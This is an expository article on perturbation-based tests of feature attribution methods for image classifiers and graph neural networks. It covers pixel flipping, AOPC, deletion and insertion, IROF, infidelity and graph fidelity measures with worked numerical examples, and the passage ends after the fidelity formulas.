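# Perturbation-based evaluation of feature attribution methods on image and graph benchmarks

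## Feature attributions and the idea of testing them by removal

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each part of an input, that measure how much each part contributed to a machine learning model's prediction. The parts of an image are usually pixels, and the parts of a graph are nodes and edges. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for computing these scores, and the methods often give different scores for the same prediction. Perturbation-based evaluation compares the methods by removing the parts that each method ranks highest, running the model again and measuring how much its output changes. This experiment is called a perturbation test, or removal test.

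*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) represents an attribution for an input with $K$ features as a list of $K$ numbers. Some methods give both positive and negative scores, while others give only non-negative ones. Sorting the scores from largest to smallest ranks the features, and the tester uses this ranking to decide which to remove first.

### An image classifier and a graph classifier

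The image example comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They trained a convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across the whole picture, on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For an image $I$ and a class $c$ the network computes a score $S_c(I)$, and they wanted to rank the pixels by their influence on that score. If the score were a linear function, $S_c(I) = w^T I + b$, the size of each weight in $w$ would give the ranking directly. A deep network is far from linear, but near one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels:

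$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Each pixel's score is the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. For a colour image, it is the largest of the absolute values for red, green and blue. These scores form a saliency map, which can be computed with a single backward pass through the network. A small change to a high-scoring pixel would change the class score a lot.

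The graph example is a classifier for MUTAG, a dataset of molecules. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes the molecules as labeled for their mutagenic effect on a bacterium. Atoms are the nodes and chemical bonds the edges. Chemists know that carbon rings and NO₂ groups may lead to mutagenic effects, so a reader would expect an attribution for this classifier to rank those atoms and bonds near the top. The nodes and edges that a method selects form the explanatory subgraph.

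A graph neural network takes in a table of node features (for a molecule, a vector describing each atom) and an adjacency matrix, which records the pairs of nodes joined by an edge. In each layer, every node collects its neighbours' vectors and combines them with its own, using weights learned in training. This process is called message passing. After three layers, a node's vector carries information about nodes up to three edges away. In node classification, the network predicts a label for each node (for example, each member of a social network) from that node's final vector, so only the surrounding neighbourhood can influence the prediction. In graph classification, which includes the MUTAG task, the network pools the vectors of all nodes into one, often by averaging, and predicts a single label for the whole graph.

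Methods designed for images must be adapted for graphs. A tester can dim a pixel gradually, but an edge either exists or does not, and Yuan and colleagues warn that a fractional edge may introduce new evidence. Structure can also matter more than any single node. In the synthetic dataset BA-2Motifs, for example, every node has the same feature vector, and the two classes differ only in whether the graph contains a small house-shaped pattern or a five-node ring.

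### Families of attribution method

Benchmarks mostly compare three families. Saliency belongs to the gradient methods, and it has a known weakness where the model's output has levelled off. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, yet the gradient at $x = 1$ is only about 0.034, so saliency makes the feature look almost irrelevant. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this by adding up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

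$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i\bigl(z(t)\bigr)\, dt, \qquad z(t) = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $z(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, and $g_i$ is the derivative of the model's output $f$ with respect to feature $i$. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so in the example the feature receives the full 0.993.

Removal methods need only the model's outputs. Occlusion, which dates to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), slides a patch across the image and records how the prediction changes at each position. LIME hides random combinations of parts and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to altered copies that resemble the original. The linear model's coefficients become the scores. RISE also hides random parts, but it scores each pixel by the average class score across the copies where that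 pixel stays visible.

The third family learns a mask, a set of values between 0 and 1 that control how much of each part of the input to keep. GNNExplainer starts with random masks over the edges and node features of one graph and adjusts them until the prediction on the masked graph carries as much information as possible about the original prediction. It repeats this for every new graph. PGExplainer trains one small predictor for the whole dataset. This predictor takes the vectors of the two nodes that an edge joins and outputs a probability of keeping the edge.

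These procedures compute different quantities, so some disagreement is expected, but the disagreement is strikingly large. Sarpong and Commey describe an earlier study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

### Why attributions are hard to check

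Choosing among conflicting maps is hard because the model's true reasons are usually unknown, which is why people compute attributions in the first place. Human judgement is an obvious but poor substitute for knowing those reasons.

Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects in photographs, using each map to draw a box around the supposed object. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their method learned from image labels alone and the winner's had more information. This was a respectable result for a network that had never been trained to locate objects, and good evidence that the maps tend to highlight them. It is much weaker evidence about what the network used to classify the images. Suppose a classifier recognises sailing boats mainly by the water around them. An accurate map would highlight the water and score far worse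 in the contest than a misleading map that traced the hull and sails.

Researchers therefore distinguish an attribution's plausibility, or how well it agrees with what people expect, from its faithfulness, or how well it reflects what the model actually used. The two can differ greatly. Adebayo and colleagues, whose experiment Sarpong and Commey recount, tested guided backpropagation, a variant of saliency that discards negative gradients during the backward pass. When they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, the method's maps looked much the same as before, so the maps cannot be much of a guide to what the classifiers had learned.

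Even a map that looks wrong is hard to interpret. The map that highlights water may accurately describe a network trained on photographs in which boats always float, or the attribution method may have failed. Sundararajan and colleagues distinguished artefacts of the data, of the network and of the method, and proposed to exclude artefacts of the method by requiring methods to satisfy mathematical axioms. One axiom is that a method must give the same attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Axioms rule out some methods, but several remain, and the axioms do not measure how well any of them performs on a particular network.

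### Necessity and sufficiency

Removal tests turn to the model itself. If a part mattered to the prediction, then taking it away should change the prediction. Let $S$ be the set of parts that an attribution selects. Write $x_S$ for the input in which only those parts keep their values, and $x_{S^c}$ for the input in which only the remaining parts do. The tester can then run two experiments:

- Remove the selected parts and compute $f(x) - f(x_{S^c})$. A large drop indicates that the selection was necessary for the prediction.
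- Keep only the selected parts and compute $f(x) - f(x_S)$. A small drop indicates that the selection was sufficient for it.

On images, deletion and insertion curves track the model's output as parts of the image are removed or restored step by step. On graphs, the corresponding measures are Fidelity+ (removing the explanatory subgraph) and Fidelity− (keeping only that subgraph). Text researchers call the pair comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and both are still used. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to language models, selecting the top 10% to 50% of tokens.

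A selection can pass one test and fail the other. If a molecule contains two NO₂ groups and the classifier needs only one of them to predict a mutagenic effect, each group is sufficient but neither is necessary, because the other still supports the prediction if one is removed. If the classifier instead requires both an NO₂ group and a carbon ring, the group is necessary but not sufficient. A correct attribution can therefore score low on one test because the model uses redundant or interacting features.

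Which test matters more depends on what the explanation is for. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant with a scientist studying protein interactions. The applicant needs every listed feature to make a difference, since acting on an irrelevant one wastes effort. The scientist can weed out a few irrelevant features but does not want to miss a relevant one. The more informative test for the scientist is therefore to keep only the selected features and see whether anything is missing.

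### What stands in for a removed part

An image classifier requires a full grid of pixels, so a tester who removes a pixel must put another value in its place, called the replacement value. Common choices for images are zero, the mean colour, a blurred copy of the same region, and noise. On graphs, a tester can delete an edge outright, or keep a node and set its features to zero.

In an image with ordinary pixel values, zero means black. If a tester tries to remove a boat's black hull by setting its pixels to zero, the image doesn't change, so the hull looks unimportant however much the classifier relied on it. Replacing the same pixels with grey might show that they were decisive. Zero doesn't always mean black, though. Simonyan and colleagues centred their training images on zero, so zero is an average colour for their network.

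Attribution methods that start from a reference input involve the same choice. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the input $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients gives each feature a score of one half when the reference is $(0, 0)$. When the reference is $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. Both results are valid, because each explains the change in the model's output from a different reference.

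The other difficulty is that the altered input may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and the model's output on such inputs may be arbitrary. For a classifier trained only on intact photographs, a photograph with half its pixels painted grey is out-of-distribution. If the score for "boat" collapses on that picture, the tester cannot tell from the drop alone whether the cause is the loss of the boat or the strangeness of the picture. Keeping only a small selection of pixels usually alters the image more than removing that selection, since almost the whole image then consists of replacement values.

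How unusual an altered input is for a model depends on how the model was trained. Simonyan and colleagues zeroed out random parts of their training images to add variety, so blanked regions were not new to their network. Few removal tests can rely on a model having been trained this way.

### Three views of how to test

Researchers disagree about how to handle this problem. One view is that tests should use the trained model unchanged, because the attribution is meant to explain that model, including any odd behaviour, and altering it produces a different model. Yuan and colleagues take this position for graphs. They recommend fidelity measures because, in their view, explanations should identify what is important to the model rather than to people.

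Others would adapt the model or the test to damaged inputs. Hooker and colleagues train a new model on images with the highest-ranked pixels already removed, so that it has seen such gaps before the test. Another option is to fill the gaps with realistic content from a generative model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of altering the input and the model was trained on, or explicitly regularised for, the altered states.

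A third group prefers to score attributions against features known to matter. Bastings and colleagues insert an artificial shortcut into text data, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether an attribution method ranks the shortcut near the top. The verification is essential because a model may not learn a planted pattern, in which case an attribution that misses the pattern could be right. Yuan and colleagues point out this problem for networks trained on synthetic graphs.

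## Removing pixels from a trained image classifier

The simplest removal tests leave the trained classifier unchanged, since the attribution is meant to explain that model. A second model trained on images with missing pixels may rely on different pixels. For example, a network that never sees a hull during training might learn to recognise boats by the water, and its behaviour would then be poor evidence about a network that used the hull.

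In an early study, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) chose not to retrain the classifiers, partly because they wanted to use other researchers' classifiers unmodified. They also argued that a heatmap, which is an attribution drawn as an image, represents how the classifier decides and need not match human intuition. In one of their examples, a handwritten 3, a map that highlights the whole digit looks sensible but doesn't explain why the classifier output 3 rather than 8 or 9. A better map highlights the middle bar and the empty space on the left where an 8 would have a stroke. An annotator outlining the digit would mark that space as background.

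The tester needs no annotators because the test uses the classifier's own outputs. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, argued that leaving people out makes the evaluation cheaper and fairer to the classifier. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications, write that people's ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and with their cultural background. They still regard human studies as the best way to find out whether an explanation helps people, but helpfulness is a different property from faithfulness. Testing the model without retraining it also saves computing time. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, estimated that retraining networks to compare their attribution methods would take 241 days on eight graphics processors.

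Defenders of these tests also have a response to the objection that damaged images are out-of-distribution. Samek and colleagues call a region highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the class score, so they fill it with random noise and average over ten repeats. A random ranking serves as a control. It damages as many pixels as the attribution's ranking does, so if the attribution's ranking lowers the score faster, the amount of damage cannot be the reason. The control is imperfect because the two rankings damage different places. Removing a compact region leaves one large hole, whereas random removal scatters small gaps across the image, and a network may react differently to the two regardless of what the missing pixels showed.

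### Setting up a test

A typical test runs as follows:

1. Choose a trained classifier and a set of images, and record the classifier's output for each intact image.
2. Compute the attribution on the intact image and rank the parts by their scores.
3. Put the replacement value in place of the highest-ranked part and record the output again.
4. Continue down the ranking, leaving the earlier parts removed, until the chosen stopping point.
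5. Average over the images and reduce the resulting curve to one number.
6. Repeat the procedure with a random ranking.

Every step involves choices. The following table shows how three groups made them. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Choice | Samek and colleagues | Petsiuk and colleagues | Rieger and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,040 from each of three collections | ImageNet validation images | 100 correctly classified ImageNet images |
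| Parts | Squares of 9 × 9 pixels | Pixels | Segments of similar colour |
| Replacement value | Random noise | Zero when deleting, blur when inserting | Mean colour of the dataset |
| Stopping point | 100 squares (15.7% of the image) | Whole image | Whole image |
| Output | Class score | Class probability | Class score divided by its original value |
| Control | Random order | Other attribution methods only | Random order and an edge detector |

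Testers usually track the score of the class the model predicted, so they don't need to know the correct label. Using only correctly classified images, as Rieger and Hansen did, leaves out the model's mistakes, which are often the predictions people most want to explain.

The size of the removed parts matters because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. A classifier can often do without a single pixel, even one inside an important object, since the pixels around it carry nearly the same information. Removing a square or segment takes away more of that information at once. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that the choice of parts can affect which methods do well. A method that finds a few pixels with an unusually large effect may do well when the tester removes pixels and badly when the tester removes segments. The reverse may be true of a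 method that finds the right region.

Most tests remove the most relevant parts first. Removing the least relevant parts first is a useful complement because the output should then stay high for as long as possible. Smaller steps trace the curve more precisely but require more computation. Removing the pixels of a 224 × 224 image one at a time would take 50,176 runs of the network. Stopping early concentrates the test on the highest-ranked parts, which people usually look at in a heatmap.

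The output can be the probability of the class, its logit (the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities) or the accuracy over many images. With two classes whose logits are 10 and 0, the probability of the first class is 0.99995. If a removal halves the first logit to 5, the probability is still 0.993, so a tester who reads the probability would see almost no effect. Sarpong and Commey define attributions on the logit, whereas Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, compute them from logits but measure the effect of removal on probabilities. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) uses accuracy, which is coarser because an image affects it only when another class overtakes the correct one.

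The replacement value can also change which method scores best. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attributions, so that readers can see such assumptions.

### Pixel flipping and the area over the perturbation curve

Bach and colleagues proposed pixel flipping in 2015, and Rieger and Hansen believe it to be the first quantitative test of an attribution method. It applies to images whose pixels are either 0 or 1. The tester switches the highest-ranked pixel to its opposite value, then the next, and records the output each time. If $r_k$ is the pixel in $k$-th place, the images in the sequence are

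$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)}_{r_k} = 1 - x^{(k-1)}_{r_k},$$

with all other pixels unchanged at step $k$.

A colour pixel has no opposite value, and a photograph has too many pixels to flip singly. Samek and colleagues therefore replaced the flip with a general function $g$ that removes the information at a location, so that $x^{(k)} = g(x^{(k-1)}, r_k)$. They summarised the result as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop from the original output:

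$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Bigl( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \Bigr) \right\rangle$$

Here $L$ is the number of removals and the angle brackets denote the average over all images. A higher value is better because it means the output fell early.

Suppose an image consists of four patches and the classifier gives its class a probability of 0.90. Two attributions rank the patches differently, and removing the patches in each order produces these outputs:

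| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Second ranking | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The drops for the first ranking are 0, 0.40, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85, which average 0.55. The drops for the second are 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.85, which average 0.39, so the first ranking scores better. Both sequences begin and end with the same images, so the difference comes from the steps in between. Stopping after one patch would give averages of 0.20 and 0.05, a ratio of 4 instead of about 1.4.

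The attribution affects this score only through the order in which pixels are removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the AOPC as an expected drop over random replacements, where only the original ranking determines which parts are replaced.

Layer-wise relevance propagation had the highest AOPC in the 2015 experiments. This method passes the output back through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer so that the total stays the same. Several of the researchers had helped to develop the method, though they noted that the test does not use its principle of conserving the total. Saliency did poorly. It did worse than a random ranking on photographs from SUN397, but better than random in the early steps on photographs from MIT Places, the collection used to train the classifier. Samek and colleagues' explanation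 was that the classifier had not been trained on images like those in SUN397. If they are right, an unfamiliar image can make a gradient-based attribution worse before the tester removes any pixels.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues continued the removal until nothing of the image was left and measured the area under the curve instead of the area over it. They added a second test that starts from an almost empty image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Let $x^-_p$ be the original image with the top fraction $p$ of its pixels removed, and $x^+_p$ the starting image with that fraction restored. Then

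$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 f(x^-_p)\,dp, \qquad \text{Insertion} = \int_0^1 f(x^+_p)\,dp.$$

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. The tester changes a fixed number of pixels at each step and adds up the area under the curve between the recorded points. If the tester instead averages the five outputs in the patch example, the deletion scores are 0.35 and 0.51, each equal to 0.90 minus the corresponding AOPC value.

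Inserting the most relevant patches first produces the same images as removing the least relevant patches first, but in reverse order. Suppose that the second ranking in the example is the reverse of the first. Inserting only the first ranking's top patch then gives the same image as removing three patches by the second ranking, and the output is 0.20. Inserting patches by the first ranking therefore gives 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90, which is the second row of the table read backwards. The average is 0.51, compared with 0.35 for inserting by the second ranking.

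This equivalence requires the same replacement value in both tests, but Petsiuk and colleagues chose different ones. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image to reduce sharp edges, because pixels inserted on a plain canvas can form misleading shapes, such as an oval patch that looks like a balloon. For deletion, they set pixels to zero, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

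The 2018 RISE paper used the two tests to compare its method with three others. On ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 and an insertion score of 0.727. The scores were 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME, and 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the gradients in a late layer. RISE also led on a second network. RISE itself works by setting random combinations of pixels to zero, so its advantage in deletion is less surprising than its advantage in insertion.

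The insertion and deletion tests sometimes rank methods differently. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 0.50 against 0.28 for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. But relevance propagation did better on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 0.014 against 0.044 for RISE. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) suggests that concentrated maps do well in deletion and spread-out maps do well in insertion. Deleting pixels in the order given by a concentrated map can remove the decisive detail within a few steps. An insertion test starts from an image far from any real photograph, and a spread-out map restores more of the secondary information that the classifier needs to recognise the scene.

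The paper prefers deletion because the images in the first deletion steps stay close to the original, but its own method also did best in deletion. Reporting both scores avoids having to choose between them and covers both necessity and sufficiency.

### Removing segments

Rieger and Hansen argued that the meaningful parts of a photograph are groups of neighbouring pixels that belong together. Their test, Iterative Removal of Features (IROF), first divides each image into segments with SLIC, an algorithm that groups adjacent pixels of similar colour. The score of a segment is the mean absolute score of its pixels. The tester then replaces whole segments with the mean colour of the dataset, highest-ranked first, and divides each output by the output for the intact image:

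$$\mathrm{IROF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{AOC}\left(\frac{F(X_n^{\prime\, l})_y}{F(X_n^{\prime\, 0})_y}\right)_{l=0}^{L}$$

Here $X_n^{\prime\, l}$ is image $n$ without its top $l$ segments, $F(\cdot)_y$ is the score for class $y$, and AOC is the area over the resulting curve. The division stops images with a high initial score from dominating the average. If the four patches in the example were segments, averaging over the five points would give the two rankings scores of about 0.61 and 0.43.

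*Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) starts the IROF curve at the first removal, leaving out the intact image. Averaging over the remaining four points would raise the first ranking's score to 0.76, so IROF scores from different papers may not be comparable.

To check whether the test works, Rieger and Hansen measured how clearly it separates a real attribution from a random one. They replaced the top 10% of segments in 40 images and compared saliency with random removal. With mean colour as the replacement value, the p-value was 0.0000036 for IROF, 0.009 for the squares of Samek and colleagues, and 0.04 for single pixels. With black, it was 0.12 for IROF and 0.06 for single pixels. Rieger and Hansen write that all of these values are below 0.05, but the two for black in their table are not. Segments therefore have a clear advantage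 only with mean colour. Even then, the result shows only that the test is sensitive, and it could be responding to something other than what the network used.

The second control was an edge detector, which marks outlines in the image and has no access to the network. On ImageNet, every method except LIME beat it. On a network that classified skin diseases, the edge detector scored 30.3, above Integrated Gradients at 29.2 and saliency at 25.7. Both methods still beat the random ranking, which scored 19.2, so a tester with only the random control would have judged them successful.

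Such scores are also hard to compare across networks. Rieger and Hansen found higher IROF scores for less accurate networks and interpreted this as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Samek and colleagues had found that the AOPC rose with accuracy as one network trained. The different formulas may partly explain the conflict. The AOPC can be larger when a network starts with a higher score, because the score has further to fall. IROF removes that advantage. An accurate network may also tolerate missing segments better, which would lower its IROF score even if its attributions were perfect.

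### Testing the size of the scores

Multiplying every attribution score by ten does not affect AOPC, deletion, insertion or IROF. Other changes can affect IROF even if they keep the pixels in the same order, because it averages pixel scores within each segment. For example, a segment with pixel scores of 0.5 and 0.5 has a higher mean than one with scores of 0.9 and 0, but squaring every score gives the second segment the higher mean.

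Tests of order are enough for a reader who wants to know where to look in an image. They cannot confirm a claim that one region contributed twice as much as another. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a test of the amounts themselves. An attribution $\Phi$ implies a prediction: if the tester subtracts a perturbation $I$ from the input, the output should fall by $I^T\Phi$, the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its score. Infidelity is the expected squared error of that prediction:

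$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Bigl(I^T\Phi - \bigl(f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\right]$$

Lower is better. Take the model $f(a, b) = 2a + b$ at the input $(1, 1)$, and let the perturbation subtract an independent random amount between 0 and 1 from each feature. The output falls by $2I_1 + I_2$. The attribution $(2, 1)$ predicts this exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The attribution $(20, 10)$ ranks the features in the same order but predicts a fall ten times too large. Its error is $9(2I_1 + I_2)$, and its infidelity is

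$$81 \cdot \mathbb{E}\bigl[(2I_1 + I_2)^2\bigr] = 81\left(\tfrac{4}{3} + 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = 216.$$

The attribution $(1, 2)$, which ranks the features in the wrong order, scores only about 0.17. Infidelity can rate a wrong ranking much better than a correct ranking whose values are on the wrong scale. This is reasonable if people read the attributions as amounts, but misleading if they only look at a heatmap. An earlier test by Ancona and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the correlation between predicted and actual changes, which does not depend on scale.

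The distribution of perturbations largely decides which attribution will win. Yeh and colleagues worked out the best possible attribution for several choices:

- For tiny changes to one feature at a time, it approaches the gradient.
- For setting one feature at a time to zero, it gives the occlusion scores.
- For moving the whole input to a reference, it is any attribution whose scores sum to the change in output, such as Integrated Gradients.
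- For removing random subsets with particular weights, it gives the Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features.

In the last three cases, the match holds after each score is multiplied by the size of the feature's change. A tester who chooses one of these perturbations has in effect already chosen which attribution method will score best. For images, Yeh and colleagues recommend removing random squares, because removing scattered pixels takes away little information.

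### Two evaluations from 2025

Infidelity needs many random perturbations for a stable estimate. Iselborn and colleagues proposed Directed Prediction Change as a deterministic alternative. It follows an ordinary removal test but also takes account of the direction in which each feature moves. Consider $f = 2a + b$ again, now at $(-1, 1)$ with zero as the replacement value. The gradient correctly ranks $a$ first with a score of 2. Removing $a$ moves it from $-1$ to 0 and raises the output by 2, which an ordinary test counts against the gradient. The gradient had in fact predicted the rise. The new measure corrects this with two signs:

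$$\mathrm{DPC}_t = \operatorname{sgn}(a_i)\cdot\operatorname{sgn}(\delta_i)\cdot\bigl(f(x^{(t)}) - f(x^{(t-1)})\bigr)$$

Here $a_i$ is the score of the feature removed at step $t$ and $\delta_i$ is the change in its value. The product is positive when the output moves as the attribution predicted. The final score is a weighted area between the curves for removing the most and the least relevant features first. It depends on the order and signs of the attribution scores but, for single features, not on their size.

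Iselborn and colleagues found that, without the correction, a removal test rated the gradient barely above random scores on linear models, even though the gradient describes these models exactly. On images of skin lesions, their measure needed 40 runs of the model per image, compared with 640 for infidelity, and had a median speedup of 9.91 times.

They describe the two as measuring the same property, but the evidence for this on images is modest. For the neural network trained on skin lesions, the rank correlation was −0.42, where −1 would be perfect agreement because low infidelity is good. They acknowledge that the measure is less accurate on images, where each step replaces many pixels. Some pixels become brighter and others darker, so adding up their changes before taking the sign can cancel them out. A deterministic test still depends on its single replacement value.

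Deletion and insertion also remain in use. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (Li and Ting, 2025) uses them to evaluate a method called DFAX. DFAX scores each feature by estimating how common the input's value is among data points that the classifier assigns to the predicted class, then subtracting how common it is among all other points. Only two of the ten test datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), contain images. Li and Ting replaced features with random values from a normal distribution and included a random ranking as a control. They compared DFAX with methods including SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and MAPLE, which fits a simple model to similar data points.

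| Method | Mean deletion (lower is better) | Mean insertion (higher is better) | MNIST insertion | FMNIST insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFAX | 0.324 | 0.771 | 0.927 | 0.498 |
| SHAP | 0.525 | 0.546 | 0.479 | 0.380 |
| MAPLE | 0.567 | 0.580 | 0.614 | 0.321 |
| Random | 0.571 | 0.584 | 0.649 | 0.312 |

SHAP and MAPLE do worse than a random ranking in average insertion score, and Li and Ting conclude that they fail a basic check. But both beat random on average deletion and on FMNIST insertion, so the failure is limited to insertion on some datasets. On MNIST, a random ranking restores pixels from all over the digit, and this rough outline may be enough for the classifier to recognize it.

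DFAX's large lead also calls for caution. Li and Ting chose each method's settings by its deletion and insertion scores on separate validation examples, so the comparison shows how well each method can be tuned to these tests. They also reject attributions built from artificial inputs because they consider a model's behaviour outside its data distribution irrelevant, yet they evaluate every method on inputs filled with random values. They defend this by distinguishing between constructing an attribution and evaluating it. That distinction resolves the inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why the classifier's response to such inputs should determine which attribution is faithful.

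## Removing nodes and edges from a trained graph classifier

Removal tests on graphs follow the same procedure as tests on images, but there are more ways to remove something. Removing pixels from an image changes only their values, whereas a graph can lose a part altogether. The tester can delete an edge, delete a node along with its edges, set a node's features to zero, or reduce the weight of the messages that pass along an edge. Each option gives the network a different input, so the measured effect of removing the same part can depend on the option used.

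### Kinds of removal

Suppose a one-layer network replaces each node's value with the average of that value and its neighbours' values. A node with value 1 has neighbours with values 4, 1 and 2. The attribution ranks the neighbour with value 4 highest, and the tester removes it.

| Kind of removal | Calculation | New value of the node |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1 + 4 + 1 + 2) / 4 | 2.00 |
| Delete the edge or the neighbour | (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 | 1.33 |
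| Set the neighbour's value to zero | (1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 4 | 1.00 |
| Halve the weight of its message | (1 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 4 | 1.50 |

Deleting the edge between a node and its neighbour has the same effect on that node as deleting the neighbour, but a different effect on the rest of the graph. If the tester deletes only the edge, the neighbour still exchanges messages with other nodes and is included when the network pools all nodes for a graph-level prediction. Setting a node's features to zero doesn't fully remove its influence either, because in a network with several layers, the zeroed node collects information from its neighbours in the first layer and passes it on in the next.

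Deleting an edge can even change messages that travel along other edges. The graph convolutional network (GCN) is one of the most widely used designs, and Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks*, write each of its layers as

$$H^{(k)} = \sigma\bigl(\tilde{A}\,H^{(k-1)}\,W^{(k)}\bigr).$$

Here $H^{(k)}$ holds the vectors of all nodes after layer $k$, $W^{(k)}$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. $\tilde{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, which divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees (their numbers of edges). A message between two nodes of degree 4 therefore has a weight of 1/4. If the tester deletes a different edge from one of them, its degree falls to 3 and the weight of the message rises by 15% to $1/\sqrt{12}$, or about 0.29, even though the edge between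 the two nodes is unchanged.

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) distinguish hard removal, which removes edges and stranded nodes from the graph, from soft removal, which keeps the whole structure and sets the weights of the selected edges to zero. They ranked attribution methods by fidelity on six datasets under each kind of removal. The three best methods differed between hard and soft removal on every dataset except the molecular dataset Benzene. They suggest one reason is that some methods select scattered edges, which form disconnected fragments under hard removal, so messages cannot pass between them.

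Graphs have no equivalent of blurring, which replaces a pixel in a photograph with a plausible mixture of its surroundings. The average of a carbon atom and a nitrogen atom is not an atom, and no training graph contains half an edge. Setting a node's features to zero can also produce a node unlike any in the training data. In BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset of house patterns and five-node rings, every node's features are all ones.

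Deleting whole edges avoids fractional values but can still introduce new evidence. The house in BA-2Motifs is a square with a triangular roof, with five nodes and six edges in total. Deleting the edge shared by the roof and the square leaves a five-node ring, which is the pattern that defines the other class. The prediction may then flip because the deletion created a ring, so the size of the change is a poor measure of how much the network relied on that edge.

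### Fidelity and sparsity

In their survey, Yuan and colleagues trace the main graph measures to a 2019 paper by Pope and colleagues, *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, which also adapted Grad-CAM and related image methods to graphs. The survey gives the measures in two forms, one based on predicted labels and one on probabilities.

Let $G_i$ be the $i$-th of $N$ graphs and $y_i$ the class that the network predicts for it. The mask $m_i$ has a 1 for every node or edge in the explanatory subgraph and a 0 for every other. Write $G_i^{m_i}$ for the graph that keeps only the explanatory subgraph and $G_i^{1-m_i}$ for the graph that keeps everything else, with predicted classes $\hat{y}_i^{m_i}$ and $\hat{y}_i^{1-m_i}$. The accuracy forms are

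$$\text{Fidelity+}^{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(1 - \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i^{1-m_i} = y_i)\Bigr), \qquad \text{Fidelity−}^{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(1 - \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i^{m_i} = y_i)\Bigr),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each is simply the share of graphs whose predicted class changes. The probability forms record how far the probability of the original class falls:

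$$\text{Fidelity+}^{prob} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{1-m_i})_{y_i}\Bigr), \qquad \text{Fidelity−}^{prob} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Bigl(f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i^{m_i})_{y_i}\Bigr).$$

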